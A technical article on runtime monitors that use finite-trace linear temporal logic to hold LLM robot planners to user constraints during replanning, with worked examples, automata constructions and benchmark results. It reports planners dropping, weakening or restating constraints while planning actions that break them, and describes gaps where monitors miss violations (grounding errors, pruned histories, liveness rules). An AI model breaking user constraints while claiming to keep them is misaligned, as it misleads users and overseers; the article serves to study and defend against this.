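# Formal monitors that hold language-model robot plans to a user's constraints as the plans are revised

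## The planner, the user's constraints and the monitor

Large language models (LLMs) now write plans for robots. A user asks for something in ordinary words, the model answers with a list of actions, and other software turns each action into motion. Users also set constraints, such as leaving the phone alone while fetching a book. The model writes a new plan whenever something goes wrong, and it may disregard a constraint in a later plan that it took into account in the first. A formal monitor is a separate program that stores the constraint as a formula in temporal logic (a mathematical language for statements about what happens over time) and checks every plan or action against that formula.

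### The planning loop

The LLM is the high-level planner. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) gives "make a salad" as a typical request and taking the lettuce out of the fridge as a typical step. A lower-level motion planner works out how the arm should travel to the fridge door. SayCan, an influential 2022 system, connected the two levels by multiplying the language model's score for each candidate step by a second score that expressed whether the robot could carry out that skill from where it stood.

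Wang and colleagues give three reasons why a plan often fails when the robot follows it to the end without feedback: the model may have written a bad plan, the robot may carry out a good one badly, or the surroundings may change in the meantime. Most systems therefore report back to the model during execution so that it can replan. These systems usually trace back to Inner Monologue, also from 2022. As *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes it, the system told the LLM whether the last action had succeeded, which objects the robot could detect and what the scene looked like, and the LLM planned again from there. A revision is a new plan produced in this way, or a replacement for the remaining steps of an old one.

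Some systems ask the planner for a revision after every action, and others only when an action fails. The more important difference here is what they give the planner when they ask. Many put the previous plan back into the prompt, which is called warm-starting. *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025) instead reconstructs the scene after a failure and plans afresh from it with the original instruction. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a framework for humanoid robots, first tries small repairs, such as a better camera angle or a slightly different hand position. Once its retries run out, it asks for an updated plan that leaves completed subtasks unchanged.

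Suppose the user limits how many times the robot may cross the hallway. A picture of the present scene shows where the robot is, but not how often it has crossed. *MoMaStage* (2026), a system for robots that drive around a building and handle objects, addresses the related problem that a repair can introduce new inconsistencies if it leaves out the accumulated state. It therefore puts every repaired plan through the same verification as the original, but this only checks whether the robot is physically in a position to take each step, not whether the plan respects the user's wishes. Much of the work on feedback doesn't address the user's wishes either. *ProLoop* (2026) lists what earlier feedback methods support as plan refinement, belief updating, verification and failure detection, all of which serve to complete the task.

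### Goals and constraints

A goal describes how things should be when the robot has finished, and a user constraint limits how the robot may get there. A robot can easily satisfy one without the other. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger obeys a constraint against picking up phones but fails its goal of delivering books.

Wang and colleagues tested robots that moved cubes, fruit and kitchen objects into baskets and onto plates, under rules about the order in which certain objects had to move. One score counted the trials in which every object ended up in its place, and a second counted only those in which the robot had also followed the rules. The difference between the scores is the share of trials in which the robot reached the goal but broke a rule. A photograph of the table at the end would not reveal those trials, just as a photograph of a tidy room would not show that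 the robot had picked up the phone and put it back. Stating a constraint therefore requires a language that can describe whole sequences of events.

The example that will serve from here on comes from Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, whose Safety Chip system had a robot deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. Four of them are enough:

- The robot must never pick up the phone.
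- It must turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book.
- It must go to the television after putting the book on the shelf.
- It may enter the hallway at most three times.

### Propositions and traces

A proposition is a statement about the robot or its surroundings that is true or false at each step. The book task needs six: `holds_phone`, `holds_book`, `coffee_on` (the machine is running), `shelves_book` (the robot has just put the book on the shelf), `at_tv` and `in_hall`. Each proposition needs a grounding, which connects its name to actual objects, places and sensor readings, so that `holds_phone` becomes true when there is a phone in the gripper.

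The trace is the sequence of values that the propositions take as the robot works. Here is the trace of a short plan that satisfies all four constraints.

| Step | What the robot has just done | Propositions that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | none |
| 1 | switched on the coffee machine | `coffee_on` |
| 2 | picked up the book | `coffee_on`, `holds_book` |
| 3 | walked into the hallway | `coffee_on`, `holds_book`, `in_hall` |
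| 4 | put the book on the shelf | `coffee_on`, `shelves_book` |
| 5 | walked to the television | `coffee_on`, `at_tv` |

A formula can refer only to the propositions in the trace, which omit nearly everything about the room. Colours, distances and people are missing unless somebody has included a proposition about them.

### Linear temporal logic on traces that end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying computer programs, in work by Amir Pnueli in 1977. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and a few operators that refer to later steps. Pnueli's traces were infinite, which suits software that has no natural end. A robot's errand has one. The standard version for traces that stop is due to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Write *last* for the final step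 of the trace. Then, at any step *i*:

- **G p** ("always p") is true if p holds at every step from *i* to *last*.
- **F p** ("eventually p") is true if p holds at *i* or at some later step, up to and including *last*.
- **p U q** ("p until q") is true if q holds at some step *j*, with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *last*, and p holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.
- **p W q** ("p weak until q") is true if p U q is true or G p is true. In other words, p must last until q comes, but q need not come.

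A whole trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The logic has one more basic operator, "next". The other operators are shorthand, with F p standing for *true* U p and G p for ¬F¬p. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) restates this definition almost unchanged. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) use it to judge LLM plans in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, because a plan is a finite sequence.

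Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F p requires p to hold infinitely often. A finite trace has a last step, where "eventually p" can only mean "p now", so G F p requires only that p hold at the end. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that F G p then means exactly the same thing. G(p → F q), which puts a condition between the two operators, still makes sense on a finite trace. It requires that whenever p holds, q holds at that step or a later one in the trace.

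The phone, coffee-machine and television rules now take one line each:

- G ¬`holds_phone`
- ¬`holds_book` W `coffee_on`
- G(`shelves_book` → F `at_tv`)

The coffee-machine formula uses W because the user wants the machine on before the robot takes the book, but has not asked for it to be switched on if the robot never takes the book. U would require the robot to switch the machine on in either case. The English sentence is vague about whether the machine must still be on when the robot takes the book, and the formula does not require it. Once the machine has been on for a single step, the formula is satisfied for good, so the robot could switch the machine off and then take the book.

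In the television formula, the proposition `shelves_book` represents an event and is true only at the step when the book goes onto the shelf. Yang and colleagues wrote the rule with the lasting condition that the book *is* on the shelf. Under the definitions above, that version is stricter than the English rule. If the book stays on the shelf until the trace ends, the condition holds at the last step, so the robot must be at the television at that step, even if it went there earlier.

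The hallway rule is easiest to picture as a counter. It starts at zero, goes up by one each time `in_hall` changes from false to true, and stays put while the robot lingers in the hallway or is somewhere else. The rule is broken when the counter reaches four. LTL has no numbers, but it can describe four separate visits one after another and forbid the pattern:

¬F(`in_hall` ∧ F(¬`in_hall` ∧ F(`in_hall` ∧ F(¬`in_hall` ∧ F(`in_hall` ∧ F(¬`in_hall` ∧ F `in_hall`))))))

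Read from left to right, the formula rules out any trace in which the robot is in the hallway, then leaves and returns at least three times. The same method works for any limit on visits that the user fixes in advance. Finite-trace LTL cannot express every kind of counting, however. For example, it cannot state that a trace has an even number of steps.

The counter runs for the whole errand and does not reset when the plan is revised. Suppose the robot has entered the hallway twice, drops the book, and receives a revised plan that crosses the hallway two more times. The revised plan would be allowed on its own, but it breaks the rule because the earlier entries also count.

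### Safety properties and eventual obligations

The phone rule and the television rule are violated in different ways. If the robot picks up the phone, it violates the phone rule at that step, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. If the robot has shelved the book but not yet gone to the television, it has not violated the television rule so far.

Conditions of the first sort are safety properties. The definition that Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses is that every trace which violates the property has a finite opening part after which no continuation could satisfy it. The phone, coffee-machine and hallway rules all qualify, with the decisive step being the moment the robot grasps the phone, takes the book while the machine has never been on, or crosses the hallway threshold a fourth time. ("Safety" is a technical word here. A rule about coffee counts as a safety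 property although nobody would be hurt.)

The television rule is an eventual obligation, which requires something to happen later. Such rules are hard to monitor on infinite traces. Whatever the robot has done so far, it could still satisfy the rule by visiting the television, or break it by taking the book down, shelving it again and never returning to the television. No finite observation can therefore determine whether the robot obeys the rule. Bollig lists G F p, which has the same difficulty, among the formulas that no monitor can be relied on to decide.

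The difficulty disappears if the trace is finite. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, written with business processes in mind, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) distinguish permanent from temporary violation. A formula is temporarily violated when it would be false if the trace stopped now, but some continuation would still make it true. The television rule is temporarily violated while the robot is between the shelf and the television. If the robot declares the errand finished at that point, the violation becomes permanent, so a monitor has to check the announcement "done" as carefully as any movement of the arm.

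"Some continuation" can include continuations that the building's layout makes impossible. Suppose the only way to the television is through the hallway, and the robot has used up its three entries and is standing on the wrong side. No permissible route remains, yet neither rule has been broken. A program that has the formulas but no floor plan will still treat the visit as possible. To detect such a dead end in advance, it needs information about the building that the logic doesn't provide.

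### Checker, monitor and shield

Three kinds of program can put these formulas to use, and the literature is loose with their names.

A checker reads a whole plan before the robot takes the first step. It predicts the trace that the plan should produce and tests the formula on that trace. Dantas and colleagues note that this lets the system reject a plan before anything irreversible has happened, but requires the complete plan to exist already. The result also depends on the prediction. For example, the plan in the table passes on the assumption that the coffee machine works.

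After each step in the trace, the monitor classifies the formula as satisfied, violated or undecided, and later observations cannot change either of the first two verdicts. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) illustrates this with p U q (p until q). A trace in which only p has held so far is undecided, because the next step may bring q and satisfy the formula, or bring neither p nor q and violate it. The monitor works without any information about how the actions are produced. Bollig treats the system in the classical case as a complete black box that might do anything, which is a reasonable starting assumption for a language model. Monitoring results based on this assumption still hold when the language model is replaced, unlike test scores.

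A monitor may report a violation too late. If it relies on the gripper's sensors, it can detect the phone only once the robot is holding it. Many systems therefore add the expected result of the planner's next action to the trace and check the monitor's verdict before the robot acts. This check covers only actions the planner has already proposed.

A shield acts on the monitor's verdict by restricting what the planner may choose or by replacing its choice. The idea predates LLM planners. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) built shields for reactive systems in general, and *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) defines a shield as a machine that receives a system's inputs and outputs and emits a corrected output that always meets the requirement. Dantas and colleagues distinguish systems that observe and report from those that observe and intervene, and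 note that papers on both kinds use the term "runtime monitoring".

Real systems combine the roles of checker and shield. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), acts as a checker when it tests a complete proposed plan against its safety formula before execution. If the plan passes, the robot receives it unchanged. If it fails, RoboGuard acts as a shield and supplies behaviour derived from the formula. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues prove that the outcome always complies with the formula, but note that safety then depends on whether the formula matches what the designer understood by safe.

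### Where a constraint can be lost

That condition applies to every such system. A constraint can be lost at four points between the user's wish and the robot's behavior, and a monitor covers only one of them.

A planner can break the user's constraints when it revises a plan. For example, if the robot fails to grasp the book, the planner may write a new sequence that omits a required visit to the coffee machine or adds a fourth trip through the hallway when only three are allowed. The formula that encodes the constraints has not changed, so a monitor that has kept the whole trace can catch the fault.

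A person or a program has to translate the user's sentence into a formula, and the formula may require more or less than the user meant, as with the two versions of the television rule. The monitor then correctly enforces the wrong rule. Grounding can fail even when the formula is correct. If the vision system mistakes the phone for a remote control, `holds_phone` stays false while the robot carries the phone across the room, and every verdict is correct for the trace that the monitor received. The user may also never have stated the constraint. Someone who forbids the robot from holding the phone probably does not want it to knock the phone off the table with its elbow either, but none of the four formulas covers that.

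## How constraints are lost when a language model revises a plan

A language model writes each revision from whatever is in its prompt at the time, and nothing requires the new plan to be consistent with the old one. The model can drop a user's constraint or loosen it. It can also still state the constraint while planning actions that break it.

### Dropped, weakened, or kept only in words

Suppose the phone is on top of the book, and the robot's first attempt to grasp the book fails. If the planner's revision begins with "pick up the phone and put it on the chair", the planner has dropped the phone constraint. If the user had stated the constraint, this counts as dropping it even if no earlier plan respected it.

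A planner weakens a constraint when it substitutes one that permits something the original forbids. After the failed grasp, it might treat the phone as off limits only until the book is on the shelf. This replaces G ¬`holds_phone` with ¬`holds_phone` W `shelves_book`. Every trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the replacement, but the replacement also admits traces in which the robot shelves the book and then picks up the phone. A formula φ′ weakens φ if at least one trace satisfies φ′ and violates φ, even if φ′ is stricter than φ in other respects.

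The rule that the robot may enter the hallway at most three times can weaken even if its wording stays the same. If the prompt for a revision leaves out the entries the robot has already made, the planner will allow three more.

A planner can also repeat the constraint and still break it. A revision might begin by stating that the phone will stay where it is, then include the step "clear everything off the table". The statement could falsely reassure someone reading the plan, but it doesn't affect a monitor, which evaluates propositions and ignores the planner's prose. For the same reason, its output doesn't show which kind of loss has occurred. The monitor reports only that `holds_phone` has become true, or would become true if the robot took the next step. If the planner has weakened the rule but the robot never touches the phone, the monitor reports nothing.

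The distinction matters more for prevention, because repeating the constraint in the prompt may help a planner that has dropped it, but there is less reason to expect it to help one that already repeats the constraint.

### AdaPlanBench

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often planners break constraints they have already been given. It has 307 household tasks, such as opening a tight pickle jar or unclogging a toilet. The planner answers in text, with no robot, simulator or camera.

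Each task has a hidden list of constraints. World constraints name objects that are missing or broken, and user constraints describe what the user dislikes. The medium-difficulty list for the pickle jar task has six unavailable objects, including a butter knife and a rubber mallet, and fourteen preferences, such as not running water over the lid. Medium-difficulty lists average 19.61 world constraints and 21.78 user constraints. Language models produced the lists by proposing plans for each task, identifying the tools in those plans and writing constraints against them, so the constraints tend to rule out the solutions a model is most likely to propose. The researchers kept a known solution to every task and removed any constraint that would exclude it.

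The planner starts with only the task. A second language model, GPT-5.4, checks its plan against the full hidden list of constraints, and a simulated user then discloses constraints that the plan broke. If the plan broke both kinds, the simulated user mentions only the world constraints. The planner revises the plan and the cycle repeats. Liu and colleagues count a violation as repeated only if the user had already disclosed the constraint, because breaking an undisclosed constraint is not evidence of forgetting. A run ends when a plan breaks nothing on the list, when the planner has used twenty turns, or when it breaks only already disclosed constraints for two turns in a row.

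The valid-plan rate is the share of tasks that end with a plan that breaks no constraint. Accuracy also requires a good plan. Three further language models grade the final plan from one to five on such matters as physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety, and the average grade must reach four on every dimension. These are the results on the medium lists:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Valid plans (%) | Repeated world violations per task | Repeated user violations per task |
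|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75 | 89.58 | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.89 | 85.34 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.32 | 90.23 | 0.065 | 0.391 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.35 | 67.75 | 0.971 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.53 | 76.97 | 0.464 | 0.895 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.53 | 91.21 | 0.124 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.32 | 83.71 | 0.114 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.92 | 80.13 | 0.150 | 0.645 |
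| Qwen3-14B | 17.26 | 73.62 | 0.296 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.38 | 82.35 | 0.242 | 0.614 |

The best accuracy, 67.75%, is a poor guide to how well planners keep constraints. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest share of valid plans but only about half of GPT-5's accuracy. In one of GPT-5's failures, it was asked to fix the damaged wiring of a table lamp and proposed tying a bag over the plug, writing a warning on the bag and putting the lamp away in a box. Such a plan can respect every listed constraint without repairing the lamp.

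The repeated violations are closer to what a monitor is meant to catch. The ten models averaged 0.295 repeated violations of disclosed world constraints and 0.503 of disclosed user constraints per task, in runs of about five and a half turns. Early stopping ended 17.91% of the runs, and each of those must contain at least two repeated violations. They therefore account for at least 0.36 of the roughly 0.80 repeated violations per task, so nearly half of the repetition, and possibly more, comes from the minority of tasks on which the planner got stuck.

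These counts do not distinguish a planner that never followed a constraint from one that followed it for three turns and then broke it. A violation counts as repeated if the user disclosed the constraint earlier and the present plan breaks it, regardless of the plans in between. The judge's list of broken constraints also does not always agree with human annotators. It exactly matched their majority verdict in 89.76% of 166 sampled turns, and differed by at most one constraint in 161 of them. Disagreement in about one turn in ten matters when planners average about 0.15 repeated violations per turn, so the wide gaps between models are more reliable than the exact figures.

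Liu and colleagues conclude that user constraints are harder than world constraints, and they have good evidence, since models did consistently worse with user constraints when the benchmark included only one kind at a time. They suggest this is because a single dislike, say of anything that produces high heat, can exclude many tools, whereas a missing iron excludes only the iron. This doesn't show that planners forget user constraints more easily. The average planner uncovered 2.43 user constraints per turn and 0.87 world constraints, so it had nearly three times as many user constraints to track, but it repeated violations of them only 1.7 times as often. However, the count of repeated user violations is probably too low, because the simulated user mentions only world constraints when a plan breaks both kinds, and any repeated user violation in that plan is left out. Once both effects are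 taken into account, planners could turn out to forget either kind more easily.

The scores will also soon be out of date. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may repeat fewer violations, or different ones. Because the tests use only text, bad camera readings and failed grasps can't explain the violations, but a robot's planner has to cope with such errors too.

### Forgetting and failing to plan

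A planner might break a disclosed constraint because it has lost track of the constraint, or because it can't find a plan that satisfies it. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues added a list of all the constraints disclosed so far to the planner's input at every turn. The share of valid plans rose, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models they tested.

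The rest of the conversation, including the user's original complaints, stayed in the prompt in both conditions, so the list only collected and repeated information the planner already had. The gain in valid plans is therefore evidence that planners overlook constraints in their prompts. This is the best-supported cause of constraint loss in this benchmark because the evidence comes from an intervention. It also means that including a constraint in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the planner will respect it. Yang and colleagues used a planner with its constraints in the prompt and no outside check as a baseline for their Safety Chip.

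Accuracy hardly changed because most of the inaccurate plans had a different problem. Once the user has ruled out the sensible tools, planners turn to methods that don't work. For example, when GPT-5 was forbidden to use the usual ways of juicing an orange, it suggested freezing the segments and letting them drip through a pair of chopsticks. Reminders don't help planners find workable methods, and a monitor wouldn't either.

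The length of the conversation may also cause models to lose constraints. Models did worse as the lists grew from about ten constraints of each kind to about forty, and the grades for plan quality generally declined from turn to turn. Neither result isolates the effect of length. A longer list leaves fewer acceptable solutions, which makes the task harder. Grades may decline over turns because a run ends as soon as the planner finds a valid plan, so the plans at turn eight come only from tasks that the planner failed to solve in seven attempts. Those plans would probably be worse than the average plan at turn one even if the planner remembered every constraint. A direct test would keep the constraints fixed and pad the conversation with irrelevant text.

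### Priority for the newest feedback

When a robot drops a book, the feedback is about the dropped book. The planner could plausibly focus on the grasp and neglect a rule about phones that it received twenty messages earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of recency bias may explain one of their most striking results.

For tasks on which the planner had failed without triggering early stopping, the simulated user explained what was wrong with the quality of the plan, and the planner had up to six further turns to improve it. Accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the share of valid plans fell by roughly 40 points for two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and by 20 for two proprietary ones. The planners seem to have fixed the weakness the user had just criticised but broken constraints that their earlier plans had met.

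However, the way the researchers selected these tasks fixed the direction of both changes in advance. A run that fails without early stopping has either used up all twenty turns, which happened once in GPT-5's 307 tasks and almost never elsewhere, or ended with a valid plan whose grades were too low. Almost every plan that entered the experiment was therefore valid but inaccurate, so the number of valid plans could only fall and the number of accurate ones could only rise, whatever the feedback contained. For example, if a planner wrote every revision from scratch and produced a valid plan 70% of the time, its share of valid plans among the selected tasks would drop from 100% to 70% after one round, even if it had no preference for recent messages.

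A second problem with reading the fall as forgetting is that the judge checks each plan against the whole hidden list, including constraints the user has not yet disclosed. If the user complains that a way of opening the jar is ineffective, the planner will probably try a different tool, and the user may have an undisclosed objection to that tool. The new plan is then invalid although the planner has forgotten nothing. The size of the fall still matters because it shows that asking for a better plan puts constraints of every sort at risk, but we can't tell from it how many of the plans that became invalid broke a constraint the planner knew.

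Recency bias is a plausible conjecture for now, and two changes to the experiment would help test it. The experiment could count only violations of constraints that the user had already disclosed. It could also add a control group in which the user asks for another plan without criticising the old one. If the number of valid plans fell just as far in that group, the cause would be the rewriting itself.

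### Revisions that depart from the earlier plan

A revised plan could also be compared with the original to find missing steps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) made a related comparison for language models that carry out tasks on websites. For 104 tasks, they compared the models' plans with reference plans based on expert annotations, before and after one round of re-planning. The planner wrote in either ordinary English or PDDL, a formal language in which every action has explicit preconditions and effects.

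After re-planning with GPT-5-nano as the planner, the share of reference steps that the plan matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in English and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL. In PDDL, the share of reference steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals and succeeded at more tasks than before.

Aghzal and colleagues measured agreement with a human plan, not whether the agent kept to the user's conditions, so the number of missing steps is not a count of dropped constraints. A revision may omit a step because the agent has already carried it out, or because the website turned out to offer another route. Steps that do mention a condition can also be hard to interpret. For example, one reference step searches for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, while the model's matching step searches for cars made before 2015. The model weakened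 a constraint if the user wanted the 1992 limit, but that year may have come from the website's own search form, and only the user's request can show which is true.

Comparing a plan with a reference plan can also make a failed plan look correct. In *EGO2WORLD*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested household planners in simulated kitchens built from annotated cooking videos, and found that the planners could choose actions much like those in the annotations and still leave the kitchen in the wrong state. Similarity to a reference plan is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing what the user wanted. A monitor that checks a formula avoids this problem because it permits any sequence of actions that satisfies the constraint.

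Some repair methods can lose a constraint even when the language model has not forgotten it. *SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds only the part of a plan affected by an error. In the paper's example, the robot can't pick up a tomato at step 7 because it has been holding a pan since step 3. The system reconstructs steps 2 to 8 and, where necessary, reverses actions the robot has already taken. During this repair, it enforces only the preconditions of actions, such as having a free hand.

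A user's rule about order is not a precondition in this sense. The robot can physically pick up the book while the coffee machine is off, so a repair that checks only preconditions may put the book first. Reversing earlier actions could also take the robot back through the hallway and use up one of its three entries. Both problems follow from the design, but Shen and colleagues do not report either as a result.

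### Histories that the system has shortened

In AdaPlanBench, the planner received the full conversation. Robots that re-plan often may not be able to use the full history, because it becomes too long to process in time. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a navigation test with eight robots in which the average request for a new plan contained 38,924 tokens (words or fragments of words) and took almost thirty seconds. The paper's pruning method reduced the average request to 9,234 tokens and about eleven seconds, while the success rate barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79.

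The method uses a small trained network to estimate how important each token is, and discards the lowest-scoring tokens in several stages. At each stage it keeps the first four tokens and the most recent tenth of the history, or the last sixteen tokens if that is more. Four tokens can hold only a fragment of a constraint, such as "never pick up the", so a constraint in the user's opening instruction survives only if the network scores it highly.

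This work doesn't address whether a user's constraint survives when the history is shortened. Its main results cover task success, the number of tokens, and delay, and the "violations" it reports are missed deadlines. Task success doesn't show that a constraint survived. In a simpler navigation test, the researchers cut the history from about 235 tokens to 20 by keeping only the most recent ones, and the robot still succeeded in every episode. If the user had begun by forbidding a particular room, that instruction could have been cut without lowering the success rate.

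Pruning can therefore remove a user's constraints from the history, but these experiments did not measure how this affects whether revised plans follow them. A simple test would be to put a constraint at the start of the history, prune the history to different lengths, and count how often the revised plan breaks the constraint. The test should include constraints that are irrelevant to reaching the goal, since a method trained to preserve useful output is probably least likely to keep those.

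Replacing the history with a summary carries a similar risk. In the baseline system that Cheng and colleagues tested, the planner revises using the original instruction, the old plan, the reason for the failure and a graph of the kitchen's estimated state. They found that over long chains of tasks, choosing what to remember matters as much as memory capacity. However, this finding concerns the state of the kitchen, not the user's wishes. The graph records objects, their locations and their conditions, so a rule about the phone would have to remain in the instruction, and a limit on hallway crossings would also need a running count.

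## How a monitor checks a plan against a formula

A monitor only has to store the parts of the robot's history that bear on its constraints. If the robot has spent an hour moving between the kitchen and the bookshelf, the monitor needs only a few facts about that hour to check the robot's four constraints, such as how often it entered the hallway. For any LTL formula, a finite number of situations is enough to track the relevant history, and checking a step means working out which situation comes next. We assume for now that the formulas capture what the user meant and that the sensors report every proposition correctly.

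### Rewriting the formula after each step

Formula progression, a technique that Bacchus and Kabanza developed for automated planning in the 1990s, shows most directly how this works. After each step of the trace, the monitor rewrites the formula into a new one, which states what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Write prog(φ) for the result of rewriting φ after the current step. The rules are:

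- A proposition p becomes *true* if p holds at this step and *false* if it does not.
- ¬φ becomes ¬prog(φ).
- φ ∧ ψ becomes prog(φ) ∧ prog(ψ), and likewise for ∨.
- G φ becomes prog(φ) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes prog(φ) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).
- φ W ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ W ψ)).

The rule for G splits "always" into "now" and "always from the next step on". Under the rule for U, "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds from the next step on.

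U and W have the same rule, so they behave identically until the trace ends. The monitor then replaces every remaining G or W formula with *true*, because nothing more can happen to break it, and every remaining F or U formula with *false*, because nothing more can happen to fulfil it. For example, Yang and colleagues translate "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with U. If the robot finishes without touching either the pie or the fish, the remaining U formula becomes *false* and the monitor reports a violation, which it would not do with W.

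### The book errand, one step at a time

Four abbreviations keep the formulas short. PHONE stands for G ¬`holds_phone`, COFFEE for ¬`holds_book` W `coffee_on`, and TV for G(`shelves_book` → F `at_tv`). HALL₃ is the long hallway formula, which allows three entries, and HALL₂ is what remains of it when the robot has two entries left. The monitor starts with all four joined by "and". This is the trace from the first section, with the remainder after each step:

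| Step | What the robot has just done | What remains to be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | PHONE ∧ COFFEE ∧ TV ∧ HALL₃ |
| 1 | switched on the coffee machine | PHONE ∧ TV ∧ HALL₃ |
| 2 | picked up the book | PHONE ∧ TV ∧ HALL₃ |
| 3 | walked into the hallway | PHONE ∧ TV ∧ HALL₂ |
| 4 | put the book on the shelf | PHONE ∧ TV ∧ HALL₂ ∧ F `at_tv` |
| 5 | walked to the television | PHONE ∧ TV ∧ HALL₂ |

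At step 1 `coffee_on` is true, so COFFEE becomes *true* and disappears. The monitor therefore accepts step 2, when the robot takes the book. If the robot had taken the book first, COFFEE would have become *false* ∨ (*false* ∧ COFFEE), which is *false*.

When the robot enters the hallway at step 3, the monitor removes the outermost layer of the hallway formula, "F(`in_hall` ∧ …)". It removes the next layer when the robot leaves. The formula therefore contains the counter from the first section, since it gets shorter with each entry.

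At step 4, the robot has just shelved the book and isn't at the television, so the inner part of TV leaves F `at_tv`, which a later step must satisfy. The rule for G also adds a copy of TV to the remainder, in case the robot takes the book down and shelves it again. Step 5 satisfies F `at_tv`, and every formula left has the form G or ¬F. If the planner then declares the errand finished, these formulas all become *true*, and the trace satisfies the four constraints.

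If the robot had picked up the phone at step 2, PHONE would have become ¬*true* ∧ PHONE, which is *false*. That single *false* would make the whole conjunction *false*, and it would stay *false* because no rule changes *false* into anything else.

The remainder is all the monitor needs from the past, so the monitor must keep it when the planner revises the plan. To check a proposed plan, the monitor copies the current remainder, progresses the copy through the steps the plan is expected to produce, and then discards the copy.

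### From formula to automaton

Rewriting formulas while the robot waits repeats work, because the same remainders recur. A program can instead compute all the possible remainders beforehand. It treats each remainder as a state, groups equivalent formulas into one state, and records which state comes next for every combination of true and false propositions. The result is an automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them.

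The phone rule needs two states, intact and broken. The coffee rule needs three because it can also be permanently satisfied. The television rule needs two, depending on whether the robot still has a visit to make. The hallway rule needs eight, one for each possible combination of entries used so far and whether the robot is inside or outside the hallway, plus one for a broken rule. Combined into a single automaton, the four rules need 29 states. Twenty-eight cover cases where the robot has broken no rule, and the last covers every kind of violation.

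Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave the best-known construction of such a monitor for Pnueli's infinite traces. It takes a longer route:

1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. Do the same for ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, delete the states from which it can no longer accept any continuation.
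3. Make both automata deterministic, so that each has exactly one next state whatever happens.
4. Run the two side by side. If the automaton for φ has run out of live states, no continuation can satisfy φ, and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for ¬φ has run out, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the formula is undecided.

Bauer and colleagues prove that the resulting monitor has the fewest possible states, and it gives its verdict at the first step where the verdict is certain. *LTL3 Tools*, a software package based on their papers, generates these monitors automatically. Each of the two final verdicts has a state that the monitor cannot leave once it enters, which *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls a trap state.

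The deletion in the second step lets the monitor catch some violations earlier than simple rewriting does. Suppose the user adds a fifth constraint, that the robot must never go to the television. The robot can still obey all five by leaving the book where it is. Once it shelves the book, the remainder contains both F `at_tv` and G ¬`at_tv`, which no future can satisfy together. Progression by the rules above would leave both undecided until the errand ended. So would five separate monitors, because each formula can still be satisfied by itself. The automaton for the combined formula reports the violation as soon as the book is on the shelf, or one step earlier if the monitor is checking the planner's next action. Progression gives the same verdicts as the automaton only if the monitor also tests whether each remainder can still be satisfied, and that test is slow for some formulas.

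The construction is simpler for traces that end. De Giacomo and Vardi translate the formula into an ordinary finite automaton, in which some states are marked as accepting, meaning the robot may stop there. Yang and colleagues use this method in the Safety Chip, which joins all the constraints with "and", stores the result as one automaton and follows the robot's actions through it. An unfinished trace is valid as long as some path leads from the current state to an accepting one. If the planner's last action is to terminate, the current state must itself be accepting.

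### What "undecided" leaves out

The three verdicts do not show how the errand is progressing. After step 4 of the book errand the robot still has to visit the television, and after step 5 it doesn't, but the verdict is "undecided" both times. For infinite traces, the verdicts carry no information about the television rule, because no finite observation can settle it. The smallest three-valued monitor therefore doesn't need the two states that track the visit. Without them, the combined automaton shrinks from 29 states to 15 and is identical to the monitor the user would have got by leaving out the television rule.

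The reason is that every condition on infinite traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a *liveness* property, as Alpern and Schneider showed in 1985. A liveness property is one that some continuation can still satisfy however the trace has begun. A monitor can detect violations only of the safety part. The television rule is pure liveness, so a monitor can never detect a violation of it. The rule about pie and fish has both parts, because p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q. A monitor for infinite traces will catch the robot taking the pie too early but cannot detect that the robot never gets to the fish.

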